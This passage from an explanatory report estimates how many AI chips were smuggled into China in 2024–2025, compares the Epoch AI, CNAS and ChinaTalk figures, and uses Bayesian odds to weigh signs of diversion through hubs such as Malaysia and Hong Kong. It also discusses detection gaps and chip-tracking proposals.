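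At an assumed $30,000 each, those 600,000 chips are worth $18 billion. If Hong Kong's imports rose by that amount with no matching rise on the mainland, the increase would look like the biggest smuggling operation yet to an analyst who didn't know about the stockpile.

The first check shows that the figure counts goods entering Hong Kong, which has its own customs agency even though American export law treats it as part of China. The second check requires data on Hong Kong's re-exports to the mainland, because the mainland's figures by country of origin would list the chips under the place where they were made. The third check normally removes a gap caused by delay, but it can't while the chips are still waiting.

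The fourth check explains the gap if the analyst subtracts the number of chips actually shipped under license rather than the number the rule might permit. If 640,000 have shipped, subtracting the full million would hide up to 360,000 smuggled chips, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 for all of 2025.

Skipping to the capacity test would be misleading here, because failing it shows only that the chips are not running in Hong Kong, as expected if they are in a warehouse. Hong Kong would almost certainly fail. Under the middle assumptions used for Malaysia, 600,000 chips need about 1,170 MW, more than 80 percent of the combined capacity of Malaysia's data centers. The licenses should name the buyers, and an inspector could then compare serial numbers in the warehouses with the shipping records. If the inspector found 550,000 chips, the other 50,000 would deserve an investigation.

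The sixth check often matters most. Grunewald observes that in most alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear business use for. Many honest start-ups are little known too, so a supplier should ask for things they would have, such as a lease, a power contract and customers. The supplier also needs to know who ultimately owns the company, which is why Cotton (2025) wanted ownership screening for Malaysia.

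Even the last check can fail if the inspector is careless. The Super Micro defendants allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. If an honest inspector can't find a chip, that shows only that it is unaccounted for. To accuse someone of diversion, an investigator needs evidence that the chips reached an unauthorized place or user, or that the seller or buyer knew they would.

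### How much smuggling to expect

Anyone judging an anomaly also needs a rough idea of how common diversion is. Estimates have changed over time. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study from a policy institute, found that smuggling was happening only "to a limited extent" but said it could grow. Epoch AI's April 2026 study gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

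The study estimates both how many chips are diverted from the lawful supply chain and how many are resold to buyers in China. A smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

To estimate diversion, Epoch starts with the 282,000 H100-equivalents in its list of indictments and press investigations. It lowers this number to account for doubtful allegations, then scales it up for undiscovered schemes. It assumes that about 25 percent of diversion is discovered, a figure influenced by detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. The main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent for this rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent.

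Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, as a simplified version of the calculation shows:

- Total diversion = credible allegations ÷ detection rate

Epoch counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. With the midpoints of both ranges, the reports allege a total of about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's median assumption is that 80 percent of this is accurate, which lowers the total to 153,000. If only 25 percent of diverted chips are detected, the full number is about 610,000. At a detection rate of 10 percent it is 1.5 million, and at 80 percent it is 190,000. Epoch's simulation, which draws random values for each input, has a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

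To estimate smuggling from resale, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such sellers, and adds the rest. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

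Epoch then averages random draws from the two results, giving more weight to the diversion one. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging draws from them pulls the median up.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems because several dealers appear on both lists. The servers that the *Financial Times* found for sale in China in 2025 may also include some of those in the Super Micro indictment, and Epoch says it can't tell how many.

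Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, covers 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds an estimate for 2025. The table gives the medians, using Epoch's conversions where the original uses only one unit.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
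|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024 | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips, because Epoch assumes that smugglers handled newer chips, about half of them Blackwells in 2025. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips. The two units are easy to confuse here, because that figure is close both to Epoch's number of chips and to ChinaTalk's number of H100-equivalents.

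The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch based much of its resale method on the CNAS model. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents in response to news of the Super Micro indictment. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers this data patchy and probably unreliable.

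Grunewald cites a report in The Information, published after Epoch's study, that the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be half of Epoch's total for both years. The allegation is based on two people who know Huang and is unproven, and it is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed had bought.

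### Why most trade is lawful and smuggling is still large

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Including smuggled chips raises China's share to about 8 percent, and the smuggled 3 percent is a little over a third of that.

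The third refers to chips inside China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could also remotely use about a million H100-equivalents located abroad. If those count as part of China's supply, the smuggled share falls to less than a quarter.

Even in total, this smuggling is small compared with recorded trade. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 466,000 chips cost about $19 billion over two years. Taiwan's exports to the United States under the three main trade codes came to $25 billion in June and July 2025 alone, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A shipment of AI servers picked at random would almost always be lawful.

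The smuggled share is higher on the routes that smugglers use. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving 18 percent elsewhere. If all the smuggled chips first went to those other countries, roughly one in six or seven of the chips sent there, measured by computing power, went on to China illegally. This is a rough guide, since the two estimates cover different periods and some smugglers shipped directly from the United States. But an analyst looking at a Southeast Asian hub should start with an estimate above 3 percent.

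The share of companies that divert chips is probably much lower than the share of chips diverted. Two buyers, Megaspeed and the one in the Super Micro indictment, account for almost 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch's list of allegations. So a hub could have a hundred honest importers and one smuggler who handles a seventh of the trade.

### From evidence to odds

Bayes' rule is a formula for combining this background with the evidence in a particular case. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 percent, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

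- New odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the analyst gave the claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Even dramatic-looking evidence has a ratio of 1 if it is equally common among smugglers and honest traders, and it then leaves the odds unchanged.

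Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 20 that an importer in a hub diverts a large part of its chips. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance if it diverts chips | Chance if it is honest | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Its imports surge | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 20 | 7% |
| It has far too little powered space for its chips | 60% | 3% | 20 | 30 to 20 | 60% |

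The surge in imports barely suggests diversion, because most honest importers also have one during a data-center boom. The capacity shortfall is much stronger evidence, because few honest companies buy tens of thousands of chips they cannot plug in. Even so, there is a 40% chance that the company is honest. It may have leased a building the analyst does not know about.

If the company had enough space, the probability would fall from 7 percent to about 3 percent. Passing the test changes the odds much less than failing it does, because in this example 40 percent of smugglers would pass. Those smugglers might have real data centers and divert only some of their chips.

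The result also depends on the prior odds. The same two pieces of evidence would raise the probability to only 13 percent if the prior odds were 1 to 200, but to 86 percent if they were 1 to 5. Two careful people can therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about a company, so it helps if each states a prior.

An analyst may multiply several ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something new. At least seven English-language articles based their reports of Malaysia's "GPU imports" for April 2025 on a single post on X. An analyst who counted each article as a separate signal with a ratio of 1.5 would get a combined ratio of 17 and raise the probability in the example from 5 to 46 percent. The articles contain only one signal, so the probability should rise to 7 percent.

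Capacity tests depend on import records because they use the number of imported chips. If a customs database lists the same shipment twice, the error creates both an apparent surge in imports and an apparent shortfall in capacity. The percentages in the table's last row should therefore describe companies whose imports have already surged. The analyst should also check the import figure against another source, such as the supplier's invoices, before relying on a ratio of 20.

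The odds of diversion needed to justify acting depend on the action. Suppose a server maker thinks letting a diverted order through would be ten times as bad as delaying an honest one. It should pause the order once the odds of diversion pass 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. The shortfall would be enough to justify a pause, but the import surge alone would not. A public accusation requires much higher odds because a false one does far more harm than a delay.

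Suspicion of a whole country also harms innocent companies. Teoh reported that financing stalled for Malaysian developers in November 2026, and many of them presumably had nothing to do with smuggling. Missing real diversion does harm too. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China while Super Micro was still supplying the buyer.

### Diversion that trade totals cannot reveal

Normal trade figures should provide almost no reassurance, though an analyst who has dismissed several false alarms may start to find them reassuring. Suppose, as an illustration, that a $100 million diversion scheme would produce a visible anomaly in national data 5 percent of the time, and that honest trade produces one 4 percent of the time. Seeing no anomaly then has a likelihood ratio of 95 divided by 96, or 0.99, which barely lowers the odds that such a scheme exists.

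Small shipments, like the 50 that C4ADS traced, are the simplest example. False labels keep some shipments out of the trade codes for computers altogether. Chinese dealers told reporters they had relabeled chips as tea or toys, according to CNAS. A customs official said the shipper of the 72 servers seized in June 2026 had listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around the restrictions, The Straits Times reports.

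A front company with good paperwork can be large and still hard to detect, because its servers arrive under the right customs code and at a real address. The Singapore company Aperia, whose former chief executive has pleaded not guilty, was one of Nvidia's first official Cloud Partners in Southeast Asia. OBON had announced a real data center. Suppliers look for this kind of status and premises in an honest customer.

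In one of the two smuggling routes in the CNAS model, a real cloud company buys chips in large quantities and diverts only some of them. Under the middle assumptions used for Malaysia, a company that bought 10,000 chips and diverted 2,000 would need 16 MW for the 8,000 it kept, compared with just under 20 MW for all 10,000. An outside estimate of the company's power supply is unlikely to be accurate enough to reveal the difference. The company would also have customers, electricity bills and a hall full of working machines to show an inspector, who would have to count serial numbers to find that 2,000 chips were missing.

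Some evidence appears only after the chips have reached China. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings according to which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside the country. The filings trace the servers from an online liquor seller's subsidiary to their current owner, a drone distributor. An analyst watching trade between hubs would have had no reason to investigate the liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

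Several proposals would give investigators data on individual chips. CNAS suggests that BIS require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. The notices would cover sales inside one country, which customs agencies never record, such as Aperia's alleged sale of 917 servers. The November 2026 rule requires a small part of this reporting, from exporters that ship to American-headquartered buyers using its exemption.

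*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, examines location verification, which would help regulators find out where chips are. CNAS proposes that buyers outside the United States periodically prove that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing them. A chip that failed to report might not be in China, since it could be broken, in storage or switched off. But the regulator would know its serial number and last owner, and could send someone to look for it.
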